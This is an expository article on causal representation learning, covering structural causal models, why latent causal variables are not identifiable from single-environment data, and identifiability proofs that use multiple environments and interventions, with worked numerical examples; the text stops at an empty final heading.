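# Causal representation learning as a route to robust generalization

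## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Causal representation learning (CRL) is a branch of machine learning that aims to find the high-level variables that produced raw data, such as pixels or gene counts, and the cause-and-effect relations among them. For example, a camera records thousands of brightness values, but someone who wants to act on the scene cares about a few quantities, such as the positions of a hand and a block. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues set out the programme in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021). They expected models built on such variables to keep working when conditions change and to predict the effects of actions.

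Causal representation learning (CRL) was proposed in response to a weakness in ordinary training. Most machine learning assumes that the training examples and all later cases are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, any dependable correlation is as good as any other. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a model will use grass as evidence of a cow. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, point out that such a model may then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Correlations can also mislead when used to predict the effects of actions. The number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well, but nobody expects adding storks to raise the birth rate. The main promised benefit of CRL is out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, which means good performance on data from a distribution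 different from the training distribution.

### A causal model of altitude and temperature

The basic tool is the structural causal model (SCM): a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and a noise term. In symbols, X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of X_i and U_i for the noise. Schölkopf and colleagues use weather stations as an example, with altitude A and average annual temperature T. With invented numbers, altitude in kilometres and temperature in degrees Celsius, the model might be:

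A := U_A

T := 15 − 6A + U_T

The second line is the mechanism for temperature, the rule that produces temperature from its direct cause. The noise U_T covers everything that makes one station warmer than another at the same altitude, such as a sunny slope. The first line is also a mechanism, though a minimal one, because the model includes no cause of altitude.

An intervention replaces one line and leaves the other unchanged. If someone encloses a station in a hall heated to 20 degrees, the second line becomes T := 20, and altitude no longer affects temperature. This is a hard intervention, also called "perfect", which cuts a variable off from its causes. The station's altitude does not change, although solving the old equation for A would put it about 800 metres below sea level. That is why the model uses the assignment sign := instead of an equals sign. A soft, or "imperfect", intervention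 changes the mechanism but may leave the causes in place. If the climate warms by two degrees everywhere, the line becomes T := 17 − 6A + U_T, and temperature still falls with altitude.

An SCM can also be used to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened in the same case, with the same noise, had one variable been different. For example, a station at 1 kilometre measures 10 degrees, and the question is what it would have measured at 2 kilometres. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe the calculation in three steps. The first is to infer the noise from the measurement. The equation gives 9 degrees without noise, so U_T must be 1. The second step is to set A to 2, and the third is to recompute the temperature, which gives 15 − 12 + 1 = 4 degrees. Stations placed at 2 kilometres average only 3 degrees, and the extra degree is the noise inferred from this station's measurement.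 Nobody can check the answer directly by observation, because the station was never at 2 kilometres, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that some critics regard counterfactuals as unscientific for that reason.

### Why one direction may carry over

If the noise terms are independent of one another, the SCM implies a particular way of splitting up the joint distribution:

P(X_1, ..., X_n) = P(X_1 | PA_1) × ... × P(X_n | PA_n)

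Each factor is the probability of one variable given its causes, so each is a mechanism. For the weather stations, this gives P(A) × P(T | A). The factorization P(T) × P(A | T) is equally valid in probability theory, and data from a single country fit both equally well. The difference appears with data from a second environment, meaning data collected under a different set of conditions.

Schölkopf and colleagues compare Austria with Switzerland. The two countries have different mixtures of altitudes, so P(A) differs, but air cools with height in much the same way in both, so P(T | A) should be nearly the same. To make the example simple enough to check by hand, suppose every station is either high or low and either cold or mild, and that 30% of Austrian stations and 60% of Swiss stations are high. These numbers are also invented.

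| Quantity | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| P(high) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| P(cold given high) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(cold given low) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(cold) | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| P(high given cold) | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| P(high given mild) | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The top three rows give the causal factorization, and only one of their numbers differs between Austria and Switzerland. The bottom three rows describe the same stations in the reverse order, and all three numbers differ. A model trained in Austria to predict altitude from temperature would estimate a 66% chance that a cold Swiss station is at high altitude, but the actual chance is 87%.

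The causal version is also easier to repair. Someone who knows the two cooling probabilities and arrives in Switzerland without an altimeter can estimate the share of high stations, h, by counting cold ones. The share of cold stations is 0.9h + 0.2(1 − h). Setting this equal to 0.62 gives h = 0.6, and Bayes' rule then gives the correct 87%. A model can therefore predict a cause from its effect in a new place, but it has to keep the cooling probabilities, which are stable, separate from the share of high stations, which changed.

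Schölkopf and colleagues generalize the example into the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the process that generates a system's variables consists of separate mechanisms that neither influence nor inform one another. Changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, and knowing some mechanisms doesn't help in guessing another. For example, a complete survey of Austria's mountains would not reveal how fast air cools with height. Although the mechanisms are independent, the variables they link can still depend heavily on one another, as altitude and temperature do. The idea is much older than machine learning. The economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation in a model of an economy leaves the rest intact, and Herbert Simon defined the true causal order as the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention.

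How far to trust the principle depends on which variables are in the model. Austria and Switzerland lie at about the same latitude, but adding stations from northern Norway changes P(T | A) too, because latitude affects temperature and the model leaves it out. Including latitude as a second cause makes the mechanism stable again. Any claim that a mechanism is stable is therefore relative to a set of variables, which CRL has to learn.

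Schölkopf and colleagues use the principle to derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, according to which small changes of distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. In their example, a finger moves and makes a block fall. The only intervention is on the finger's position, and the block's position then follows by its usual mechanism. But many pixels change in the image, and all of them might have changed if the camera or the lighting had moved. So a learner can use sparsity to choose among the many ways to describe the scene, and should prefer one in which changes between environments are few and local.

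The words "small" and "usually" are vague, so the hypothesis has to be made more precise before it can be used on real data. Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, applied it to the World Values Survey, with countries as environments, survey answers as the raw data and cultural values as the hidden variables. They had to add a threshold that excludes negligible shifts, since a finite sample cannot reveal them. They also note that in practice interventions are usually soft and affect several variables at once, rather than just one.

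### From pixels to causal variables

Classical work on causality assumes that someone has already chosen the variables, such as altitude and temperature. With images, no one has made that choice. Pixels are poor candidates because the same pixel can show a finger in one image and a table in the next. Moran and Aragam (2026) write in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that intervening on a single pixel is generally not meaningful.

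CRL therefore assumes that the observation X comes from latent causal variables S_1, ..., S_n, which nobody measures directly:

X = G(S_1, ..., S_n)

G is the mixing function. For the finger and the block, it works roughly like a camera, turning their positions into an image. The latent variables have their own SCM, S_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i). The learner doesn't know G or the latent variables, and usually doesn't know the causal graph. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) formalize this setup in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*. They assume that all environments share one mixing function and one underlying SCM, and that environments differ only through interventions on some of the mechanisms. They also assume that G is smooth and invertible, so that each image fixes the values of the latent variables. A block hidden completely behind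 a hand violates this assumption, because the image doesn't determine the block's position.

Schölkopf and colleagues sketch a neural network whose three parts follow this account. An encoder reduces the image, say 4,096 pixels, to a few numbers that stand for the noise terms U_1, ..., U_n. A latent causal model then computes the causal variables from the noise in causal order, first the finger's position, then the block's position from the finger's position and the block's own noise. Finally, a decoder, which corresponds to G, turns the causal variables back into an image. Training adjusts all three parts until the output image matches the input. To predict the effect of an intervention, one keeps the noise values, overwrites the assignment for the finger, recomputes the block's position and decodes the result. This is the same calculation as for the station moved to 2 kilometres, except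 that it starts and ends with an image.

A network can reproduce its input without its middle part being causal. Engineers who know the causal graph can build it into the network. Otherwise, Schölkopf and colleagues concede, they may end up training a plain autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, with the causal graph hidden somewhere in the decoder. Infinitely many choices of latent factors fit the same set of images equally well, so the method needs further information, such as data from several environments.

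### What the proposal promised and what it lacked

The 2021 paper connects CRL to three aims that machine learning already had. One was to learn disentangled representations, in which each coordinate, or block of coordinates, tracks one underlying factor. Much earlier work had looked for statistically independent factors, which amounts to assuming a causal graph with no arrows. That assumption is too strict. Forks and knives, for example, tend to appear together, yet a useful representation would still treat them as separate things. An SCM allows factors to depend on one another.

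The second aim was reusable mechanisms. If the world consists of modules, a model with matching modules should have to relearn only the few that have changed, so it should need fewer examples in a new setting. A vision system, for instance, could use one component to compensate for brightness everywhere, instead of a separate face recognizer for each level of light. The third aim was an internal world model that supports intervention, so that an agent can try out actions before taking them. A model of correlations alone cannot do this reliably, for the same reason that it fails in the stork example.

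Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledged several obstacles. The abstract variables have to come from low-level data. Researchers did not agree on which aspects of data reveal causal relations. The usual test, on held-out examples from the same dataset, may not show whether a model has learned anything causal, so the field might need new benchmarks with known environments and interventions. Even in the limited cases that researchers understood, they often lacked algorithms that were numerically sound and worked at scale. This last problem has persisted. Moran and Aragam wrote in January 2026 that no general framework for estimating these models had emerged, and Garg and colleagues still describe the field as mostly theoretical.

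### Recovery, benefit and necessity

Whether the proposal works breaks down into three questions, and a good answer to one settles neither of the others.

Recovery is the question of whether a method can find the causal variables from data that someone could realistically collect. It is difficult partly because success is hard to define. Schölkopf and colleagues accept that full recovery may often be unreasonable, and that the right level of detail depends on the task and on the available interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) goes further and argues that when two sets of latent variables account for the interventions equally well, calling one of them the ground truth is arbitrary. On that view, a method could recover only a family of equally good descriptions. That might be enough to predict the effects of actions, but it weakens the claim that a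 method can find the one correct set of variables behind an image.

The question of benefit is whether a model that has the causal variables does better when the distribution shifts. The 2021 paper proposes a strict measure, the worst average error over every distribution that a chosen set of interventions could produce. It warns that if the training environments cover only part of that set, the error on the rest may be arbitrarily large. A wrong causal assumption can also do harm. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider patient data from several hospitals. If the disease causes the measurements, as it does with symptoms, it makes sense to require features whose distribution among patients with the same diagnosis does not vary between hospitals. If the measurements instead help cause the outcome, the same requirement makes the model discard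 information it needs. Schölkopf and colleagues themselves asked for compelling evidence of advantages on real tasks, and Moran and Aragam still list how and when causal representations improve OOD generalization as an open question.

CRL is necessary for robust generalization only if other kinds of training cannot achieve it. Schölkopf and colleagues raised this objection themselves, asking "Why can't we just train a huge model" on data that include all the interventions. They granted that bigger models with more data often beat OOD benchmarks, at least in the short term. They mainly replied that nobody can verify in advance that the data are diverse enough, and that where causal assumptions hold, a learner that uses them should do better than one that does not. The first point is weaker than it looks, because the variables CRL can recover also depend on which shifts and interventions the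 data contain. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that agents that cope with a wide enough range of shifts must have a causal model, but this does not show that CRL is necessary, since a large network might acquire such a model from ordinary training without any causal objective.

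## Why ordinary data cannot single out the causal variables

A learner that has only photographs of a finger and a block, all taken under the same conditions, can estimate the distribution of those photographs, but that may not be enough to find the causal variables behind them. If two models with different latent variables imply exactly the same distribution, the learner cannot tell which is correct, even with more photographs of that kind or a larger network. Identifiability rules this out because it means that the data and the stated assumptions determine the latent variables, up to a stated ambiguity.

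### What counts as recovery

Let θ stand for a whole model, meaning a mixing function together with a distribution for the latent variables, and let P_θ(X) be the distribution of observations that it implies. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call a model identifiable up to an equivalence relation ~ if

P_θ(X) = P_θ′(X) implies θ ~ θ′.

Any two models that agree on the observations must then agree on the latents, apart from differences that ~ permits. Some differences are harmless. No photograph shows whether the finger is variable 1 or variable 2, or whether its position is in centimetres or inches. With F for the finger's position and B for the block's, the usual classes look like this:

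| The data fix the latents up to | What a learner might return |
|---|---|
| Order and scale | 2.54B and −F |
| Order and a separate transformation of each variable | B³ and −F |
| Blocks of variables | Two mixtures of the finger's horizontal and vertical position, free of any trace of the block |
| Mixtures with ancestors | F and B + 3F |

The second row is Moran and Aragam's definition of disentanglement. Recovering blocks of variables is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the finger affects the physical block. The last row is weaker than it looks, because B + 3F changes whenever the finger moves, even if the block is glued to the table.

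### A rotation that no photograph can reveal

Suppose a block's position S_1 and a lamp's brightness S_2 vary independently, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

S′_1 = (S_1 + S_2)/√2

S′_2 = (S_2 − S_1)/√2

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. A decoder for the new pair can undo the rotation and then draw the image as before, so the two models fit every dataset equally well. For example, a photograph with the block at 1 and the lamp at 1 has new coordinates of about 1.41 and 0, and the new decoder turns these into the same photograph.

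The two models differ when used to plan an action. Raising S′_1 by one unit moves the block by 0.71 and brightens the lamp by 0.71, so no single coordinate in the new model moves the block alone. If a new room has a brighter lamp, both coordinates of the new model shift, although only the lamp has changed. Rotating by any other angle would also give a model that fits equally well, and it would mix the two variables unless the rotation only swapped them or flipped their signs.

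Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises for any continuous independent factors, not only Gaussian ones. Their construction passes each factor through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then through the inverse of the Gaussian one, which makes it Gaussian. It then rotates the Gaussians and reverses the first two steps. For example, two uniform factors with values 0.9 and 0.5 become 1.28 and 0 as Gaussians, 0.91 and −0.91 after the rotation, and 0.82 and 0.18 when converted back. The new factors are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the old ones.

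Statisticians have long known the linear version of this problem, and *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews its solution. When the mixing is linear and the independent factors are not Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover them up to order and scale. This fails when the mixing is nonlinear, because the decoder can absorb any reshaping of the factors. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Later work usually cites their 1999 journal paper.

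Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) point out in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* that, judged by independence alone, a single pixel would absurdly pass as one of the hidden factors. Suppose we replace the brightness of a second pixel with its rank among all photographs in which the first pixel is equally bright. If brightness is continuous, this rank is uniformly distributed whatever the first pixel's brightness, so it is independent of the first pixel.

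### What 12,000 trained models showed

By 2018 several research groups had nevertheless built methods for separating factors without labels. Most were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder with noisy coordinates and a penalty that pulls them towards independent Gaussians. The variants used stronger or different penalties. Locatello and colleagues tested six of these methods by training more than 12,000 models, one for every combination of method, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets with known factors.

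On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A good seed with a poor setting often scored higher than a bad seed with a good setting. Users cannot reliably identify the good runs, because computing the scores requires the true factors, and measures that don't require them, such as reconstruction error, were not a reliable guide. Settings that had scored well on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials on the same dataset with a new seed, and in 59.3% of trials on a different dataset.

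The theorem alone does not imply such failures, because real images have structure, and a method whose built-in preferences happen to match that structure could still succeed, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment showed that the preferences of these six methods were not dependable even on simple images. It also gave no sign that higher scores reliably reduced the number of labelled examples needed for a later task, but this is weak evidence against a benefit because few of the models had separated the factors well. The scores are also imperfect measures. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reported that different metrics do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

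### Why causal links make it harder

Independence was at least a criterion, if an insufficient one, and causally linked variables usually fail it. Suppose the finger pushes the block and the true model is

F := U_F

B := 0.8F + 0.6U_B

with independent standard Gaussian noise. Both positions then have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A second model reverses the arrow, with B := V_B and F := 0.8B + 0.6V_F, and gives the same joint distribution. A third has no arrows at all. Its latents are the noise terms U_F and U_B, and its decoder computes the block's position before drawing the picture. A method that looks for independent factors would prefer this third model, which has no variable for the block's position.

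All three models produce the same photographs, but the first two predict different results if someone shifts the block one unit by hand. The finger stays still in the first model and moves by 0.8 units in the second. In the third, raising U_B by about 1.67 imitates the shift, but holding the block at a fixed position would require adjusting U_B for each value of U_F.

Moran and Aragam separate statistical identifiability, which concerns the latent variables and the mixing function, from causal identifiability, which concerns the graph. Choosing between the first two models is a causal identifiability problem, and it would remain even if we had measured F and B directly. In CRL the two problems also interact. Magliacane (2026), in the lecture *Causal Representation Learning*, stresses that when the causal model is unknown, a learner cannot find it and the variables separately. The remedies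 are to restrict the model or to use richer data, such as interventions, time series or paired views of the same scene.

### A label that shifts the latents

The simplest way to enrich the data is to observe one extra variable, u, such as a class label, a time index or the room where someone took the photograph. Observing u helps if the distribution of the latents changes with it.

We can add a second room to the block and lamp example, where the lamp's brightness has variance 4 instead of 1. The true variables are still independent within each room, but in the second room the rotated ones have variance (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. A learner that requires independence within every room can therefore rule out the rotation.

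Only some changes help rule out the rotation. If the lamp in the second room is only brighter on average, the covariance of the rotated pair stays at zero and the rotation still fits the data. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the data always leave a rotation undetermined when u shifts only the means of Gaussian latents. The rotation also fits the data if both variances always grow by the same factor.

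Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) turns this idea into a general method. A standard VAE uses one fixed distribution for the latents, whereas iVAE learns one that depends on u. The guarantee rests on four main assumptions:

- The mixing function is injective, so different latent values never give the same noise-free image.
- The latents are independent of one another once u is known.
- Each latent's distribution given u belongs to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian, with k parameters that u can change.
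- With n latents, there are at least nk + 1 values of u at which these parameters vary in sufficiently different ways.

Two latents with changing variances need three rooms, and ten latents with changing means and variances need 21. Under these assumptions and some smoothness conditions, the data determine the latents up to their order and a separate transformation of each. This also requires that u change at least two parameters per latent, or one of a suitable kind, such as the variance.

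Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on artificial data with five latents and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, using the segment number as u. They scored it by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between the true latents and the learned coordinates matched to them, where 1 is perfect. iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two of the disentanglement variants failed to recover the latents. The data were built to satisfy the theorem, so the result shows that training can recover the latents when the theorem's conditions hold, but not how often real data meet those conditions. The published paper also extended the theorem to discrete observations. Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew that extension after finding an error in the proof, although their experiments suggest that recovery is still possible with discrete data.

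The second assumption is the most restrictive for CRL. The finger and the block remain dependent within any one room, so iVAE does not cover them. If the distributions of their noise terms differ between rooms, iVAE could at best recover those terms, which would give the model with no arrows again.

### Restricting the mixing, and discrete variables

The other remedy is to assume more about the model. The rotated decoder is usually more complicated than the true one, and a strong enough restriction excludes it. Moran and Aragam describe several such restrictions. One requires anchor features, which are measurements that depend on a single latent. A weaker one, the subset condition, requires that the measurements affected by one latent are never a subset of those affected by another. These assumptions are plausible for a school test, where each question draws on a few skills, but less so for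 photographs, where an object that can move anywhere can affect any pixel. Another approach assumes that the latents form distinct Gaussian clusters and that the mixing function is piecewise linear. This determines the latents up to order, scale and shift without any u. But a decoder with many small linear pieces can closely approximate a smooth one, so in a finite dataset a wrong model may still fit almost as well.

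Discrete latents help more, because rotating on/off variables by 45 degrees does not produce on/off variables. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, use this to obtain a guarantee from a single environment, without interventions or a variable u. Four binary latents have 16 joint states. With enough measurements of each latent, models that fit equally well can differ only in how they label these states, which leaves 16!, or about 21 trillion, possibilities. The subset condition reduces these to 384, which come from reordering the four latents and swapping "on" and "off" for each. A monotonicity assumption, under which a measurement is higher when all the latents it depends on are on than when any of them is off, rules out the swaps and leaves only the 24 orderings. The result holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, and the number of latents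 must be given.

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues measured error by the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edge changes needed to turn the estimated graph into the true one. With 13 latents, 39 measurements, 81 true edges and 7,000 samples, the average SHD was about 1 for Gaussian measurements and 14 for yes-or-no measurements. They also applied the method to response times from 620 students on 29 mathematics questions. The resulting graph linked knowing, applying and reasoning in a plausible order, but nobody knows the true graph.

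Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on images for which the correct graph is known. They used 10,000 rendered pictures of a seesaw, in which two balls on one side are likely to raise a ball on the other, revealing a fourth. The method recovered the graph exactly, but the task was favourable. Each picture had been reduced to a 16-by-16 mask showing only the balls, and each ball stayed near a few fixed places, so most cells of the mask depended on at most one latent. The design also departs from the theorem, which requires every combination of latent values to be possible, because the fourth ball is never visible while the seesaw is down.

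Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee fixes the graph only up to Markov equivalence, so graphs that imply the same conditional independences remain indistinguishable. This doesn't matter for the seesaw, because two independent causes share one effect, and that pattern determines the direction of every arrow. With only a finger and a block, recorded as two on-or-off variables, the arrow between them could point either way.

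## Proofs for data from several environments and interventions

Interventions can help determine which variables underlie the images and which way the causal arrows between them point, neither of which can be determined from a single environment. The learner sees only images from before and after an intervention, not the mechanism that changed, so it must infer the change from the difference between the two distributions.

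Most of the proofs make the same comparison. The density of an image x is the density of the latent variables that produced it, multiplied by a factor that depends only on how the mixing function stretches space at that point. If both environments share the mixing function, dividing one density by the other removes this factor, and it also removes every mechanism that did not change. With p_0 for the density before an intervention on S_i and p_1 for the density after it,

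log p_1(x) − log p_0(x) = log p_1(S_i | PA_i) − log p_0(S_i | PA_i).

A learner can estimate the left side from images alone, for example by training a classifier to tell the two environments apart. The right side involves only the target and its direct causes.

### Two hidden variables and two sensors

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Writing C for the cause and E for its effect, the latent model is

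C := U_C

E := −C + U_E

with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Two sensors record mixtures of the latents:

X_1 = 2C − 2E

X_2 = 2E − C

In a second environment, an intervention reduces the variance of C from 1 to 1/4. The learner has only the sensor readings, but it can estimate their covariance matrix in each environment and invert it.

| Entry | Covariance before | Covariance after | Inverse before | Inverse after | Difference of inverses |
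|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 with X_1 | 20 | 8 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 3 |
| X_1 with X_2 | −16 | −7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| X_2 with X_2 | 13 | 6.25 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The difference of the inverses is a matrix with 3 in every position. This matrix has rank 1, so its quadratic form depends on a single direction. The form equals 3(X_1 + X_2)², and X_1 + X_2 is C. The learner has therefore found a formula for the hidden cause without knowing the mixing function or the target.

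The inverse covariance works because it determines the Gaussian log-density, where each mechanism contributes one squared term. These terms sum to C² + (E + C)² before the intervention and 4C² + (E + C)² afterwards, a difference of 3C². The covariances themselves differ along another direction, (4, −3), which describes how a change in C affects the two sensors, partly through E.

The effect is still undetermined because, as Squires and colleagues point out, a model with latents C and E + C and no arrow between them fits both environments equally well. Suppose the experimenter adds a third environment with a hard intervention on E, which draws E at random with variance 1/4 regardless of C. The term (E + C)² becomes 4E², and the difference from the ordinary environment now has rank 2 because it involves both E and E + C. Squires and colleagues prove that the rank is 1 when the target has no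 causes and 2 when it has some, so the learner can tell that this target has a cause. It can also identify the target, because C and E are independent in the third environment and the only combinations of the sensors uncorrelated with C are multiples of X_1 + 2X_2, which equals 2E. In the ordinary data, 2E falls by 2 for each unit of C, which gives the arrow and its strength.

The general theorem covers any number of latents that depend linearly on one another, with a linear, invertible mixing function. Observational data and one hard intervention on each latent determine the causal graph and identify the latents up to order and scale. If any latent is not intervened on, recovery can fail.

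### What a soft intervention leaves open

Now suppose that the third environment only weakens the influence of C, so that E := −0.5C + V_E, where V_E is the new noise. The combination uncorrelated with C is E + 0.5C, and a learner who wrongly assumed a hard intervention would return this mixture. A learner who allows for soft interventions cannot distinguish E from any other variable of the form E′ = E + aC. The ordinary mechanism of E′ is E′ := (a − 1)C + U_E and its changed mechanism is E′ := (a − 0.5)C + V_E, so the change in E′ also looks like a soft intervention.

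The arrow from C mostly remains. Setting a = 1 would remove it from the ordinary environment, but the intervention would then have to create an arrow, which the theorems rule out. In larger graphs, Squires and colleagues show that soft interventions reveal which variables are ancestors of which, but not whether an ancestor acts directly or only through other variables. Each latent may also be recovered mixed with its ancestors.

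Even this fails if the intervention changes only the noise. With E := −C + V_E, the variable E + C is independent of C in both environments, so a model with no arrow between C and E + C fits perfectly. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proves that when every intervention changes only the noise, any causal graph is compatible with the data.

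The guarantee does not hold for a soft intervention, even one that leaves only a very weak influence. The practical error may be small when the remaining influence is weak. For example, if the intervention reduces the coefficient of C to −0.01, a learner that treats it as hard returns E + 0.01C instead of E.

### From linear to nonlinear mixing

The pixels in a camera image are not a linear function of the positions of the objects it shows. Two results from 2022 and 2023 relax the linear assumption, one by restricting the mixing function and the other by restricting the latents.

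*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the mixing function is a polynomial. It assumes very little about the latents, which may have any causal graph, even one with cycles. The first of the proof's two steps shows that an autoencoder with a polynomial decoder of the right degree recovers the latents up to a linear transformation and a shift. For instance, with a single latent S and quadratic decoders, the learned coordinate t and its square t² must both be at most quadratic in S. If t contained an S² term, t² would contain S⁴, so t must have the form aS + b.

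The second step uses a hard intervention that holds one latent at a fixed value. In photographs where someone has clamped the block at one height, the learner looks for a linear combination of its coordinates that stays constant. As long as the other latents still vary in every direction, any combination that includes them also varies, so the constant one must be the block's height, up to shift and scale. The variable can be constant for any reason, so photographs selected for having the same background colour would also work.

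Some soft interventions also work, because the proof can use a variable's range instead of its distribution. Suppose one ball normally restricts where another can be. If an intervention weakens this influence enough that the second ball can appear anywhere in the box, its range no longer depends on the first ball, even though their positions remain correlated. When the target's range is independent of every other latent, the learner can isolate the target. The proof requires latents with bounded ranges, which excludes Gaussian ones. For mixing functions that are not polynomials, Ahuja and colleagues obtain only approximate recovery, and intervening to set each latent to one fixed value is no longer enough.

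Buchholz and colleagues allow any smooth, invertible mixing function but require linear latents with Gaussian noise. The log ratio of densities is then still a quadratic function of the latents, as 3C² was in the sensor example. The images that share a given value of the ratio now form a curved surface, but the low rank still constrains its shape. One intervention per latent, hard or soft, determines the mixing function up to a linear map, and the results of Squires and colleagues then apply to the remaining linear problem. Here a hard intervention must draw its target's value at random, because fixing the target at one value, as Ahuja and colleagues do, can make recovery impossible when the mixing function is this flexible. Buchholz and colleagues also give a counterexample showing that recovery can fail when the noise is unrestricted.

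They turned the theorem into a method that trains a network to distinguish each intervention from ordinary data, using a final layer with the quadratic form the theory predicts. On artificial data with 10 latents and 100 nonlinear measurements, the method reached an MCC of 0.98, compared with 0.62 for an ordinary VAE, and an average SHD of 1.6 on graphs with about 20 edges. The interventions in this test also shifted the target's mean. The theorem still holds without such a shift, but training often failed to find the best solution. The method later failed on photographs from a physical experiment.

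### Two hard interventions on each variable

The quadratic shape no longer holds if neither the latents nor the mixing function has a restricted form. von Kügelgen and colleagues compensate by using a second hard intervention on each latent. The target of the two interventions doesn't depend on its causes in either environment, so the ratio of the two densities is a function of the target alone. A learned coordinate whose own ratio matches this function everywhere can depend only on the target, provided that the ratio is strictly increasing or decreasing.

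The data then determine the graph and the latents, up to the order of the latents and a separate transformation of each. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no amount of interventional data can remove these ambiguities without more direct supervision. Because the scale of each variable remains arbitrary, the model cannot predict the exact outcome of an action, but it preserves a measure of how strongly one variable influences another. For only two latents, observational data and one hard intervention on each are enough, if the original and changed mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other.

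Their theorem requires the learner to know which two environments share a target, but not what each intervention targets. This is a stronger assumption than it seems. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, prove that for interventions on single variables, knowing which ones share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from the arbitrary numbering of the variables.

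*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for known pairs by adding observational data. Its proof uses the score function, which is the gradient of the log density (its slope along each coordinate). An intervention changes one term of the log density, which contains only the target and its direct causes, so the slopes along all other latents stay the same.

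In the sensor example, a hard intervention that gives E a variance of 1/4 changes the slope along E by C − 3E and the slope along its cause, C, by C + E. If a second hard intervention gives E a variance of 1, the slope along E differs by 3E in size between the two intervened environments, while the slope along C is the same in both. If the learner had wrongly chosen C and E + C as its latents, both slopes would differ. The true latents therefore produce the fewest differences, exactly one per pair of environments, and mixing them can never reduce that number.

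The algorithm estimates score differences between environments from the observations and uses each candidate encoder to convert them into latent coordinates. It then chooses an encoder that leaves the fewest nonzero entries in the converted differences. It finds the parents of each target by comparing the intervened environments with ordinary data. If the pairs are unknown, the algorithm tries every pairing, and the proof shows that wrong pairings violate at least one of the algorithm's constraints. The number of pairings grows from 120 with five latents to more than 3.6 million with ten.

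In practice, the difficulty is estimating the scores. Varıcı and colleagues tested the version with known pairs on five latents and 100 measurements. With exact score differences, the average SHD was 0.02. With estimated ones it was 5.0, about as many errors as the graphs had edges on average. The test was also favourable because the encoder already had the correct functional form and had to learn only a matrix.

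### Several targets in one environment

A real intervention may act on several variables at once. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023) handles this case for linear mixing and interventions that fix their targets. Its example has three latents and three environments, each of which fixes a different pair. Only one true latent varies in each environment, for a total of three across environments, but a typical linear mixing makes all three coordinates vary in every environment, for a total of nine. The learner looks for the representation with the smallest total. This identifies the latents up to order and scale if, for any two of them, some environment fixes one and leaves the other free. No environment needs to intervene on only one variable, and a well-chosen set of environments can be smaller than the number of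 latents.

Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, extend the score method to interventions that leave their targets random. Let a, b and c be the changes in score from intervening on each of three latents alone. Environments with interventions on pairs of these latents have changes a + b, a + c and b + c. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third leaves 2a, which is twice the change from intervening on the first latent alone. The targets are unknown, so the method has to search for combinations that simplify the score differences in this way.

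The trick requires the lists of targets to be linearly independent, so it fails if two latents always change together. It also assumes that a latent's mechanism changes in the same way in every environment that targets it, so that the terms cancel. Under these and some further regularity conditions, hard interventions give full recovery for latents with additive noise. Soft interventions again give recovery up to mixtures with ancestors. With linear mixing, Varici and colleagues therefore get the same guarantees as for single-target interventions.

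### Environments in which anything may change

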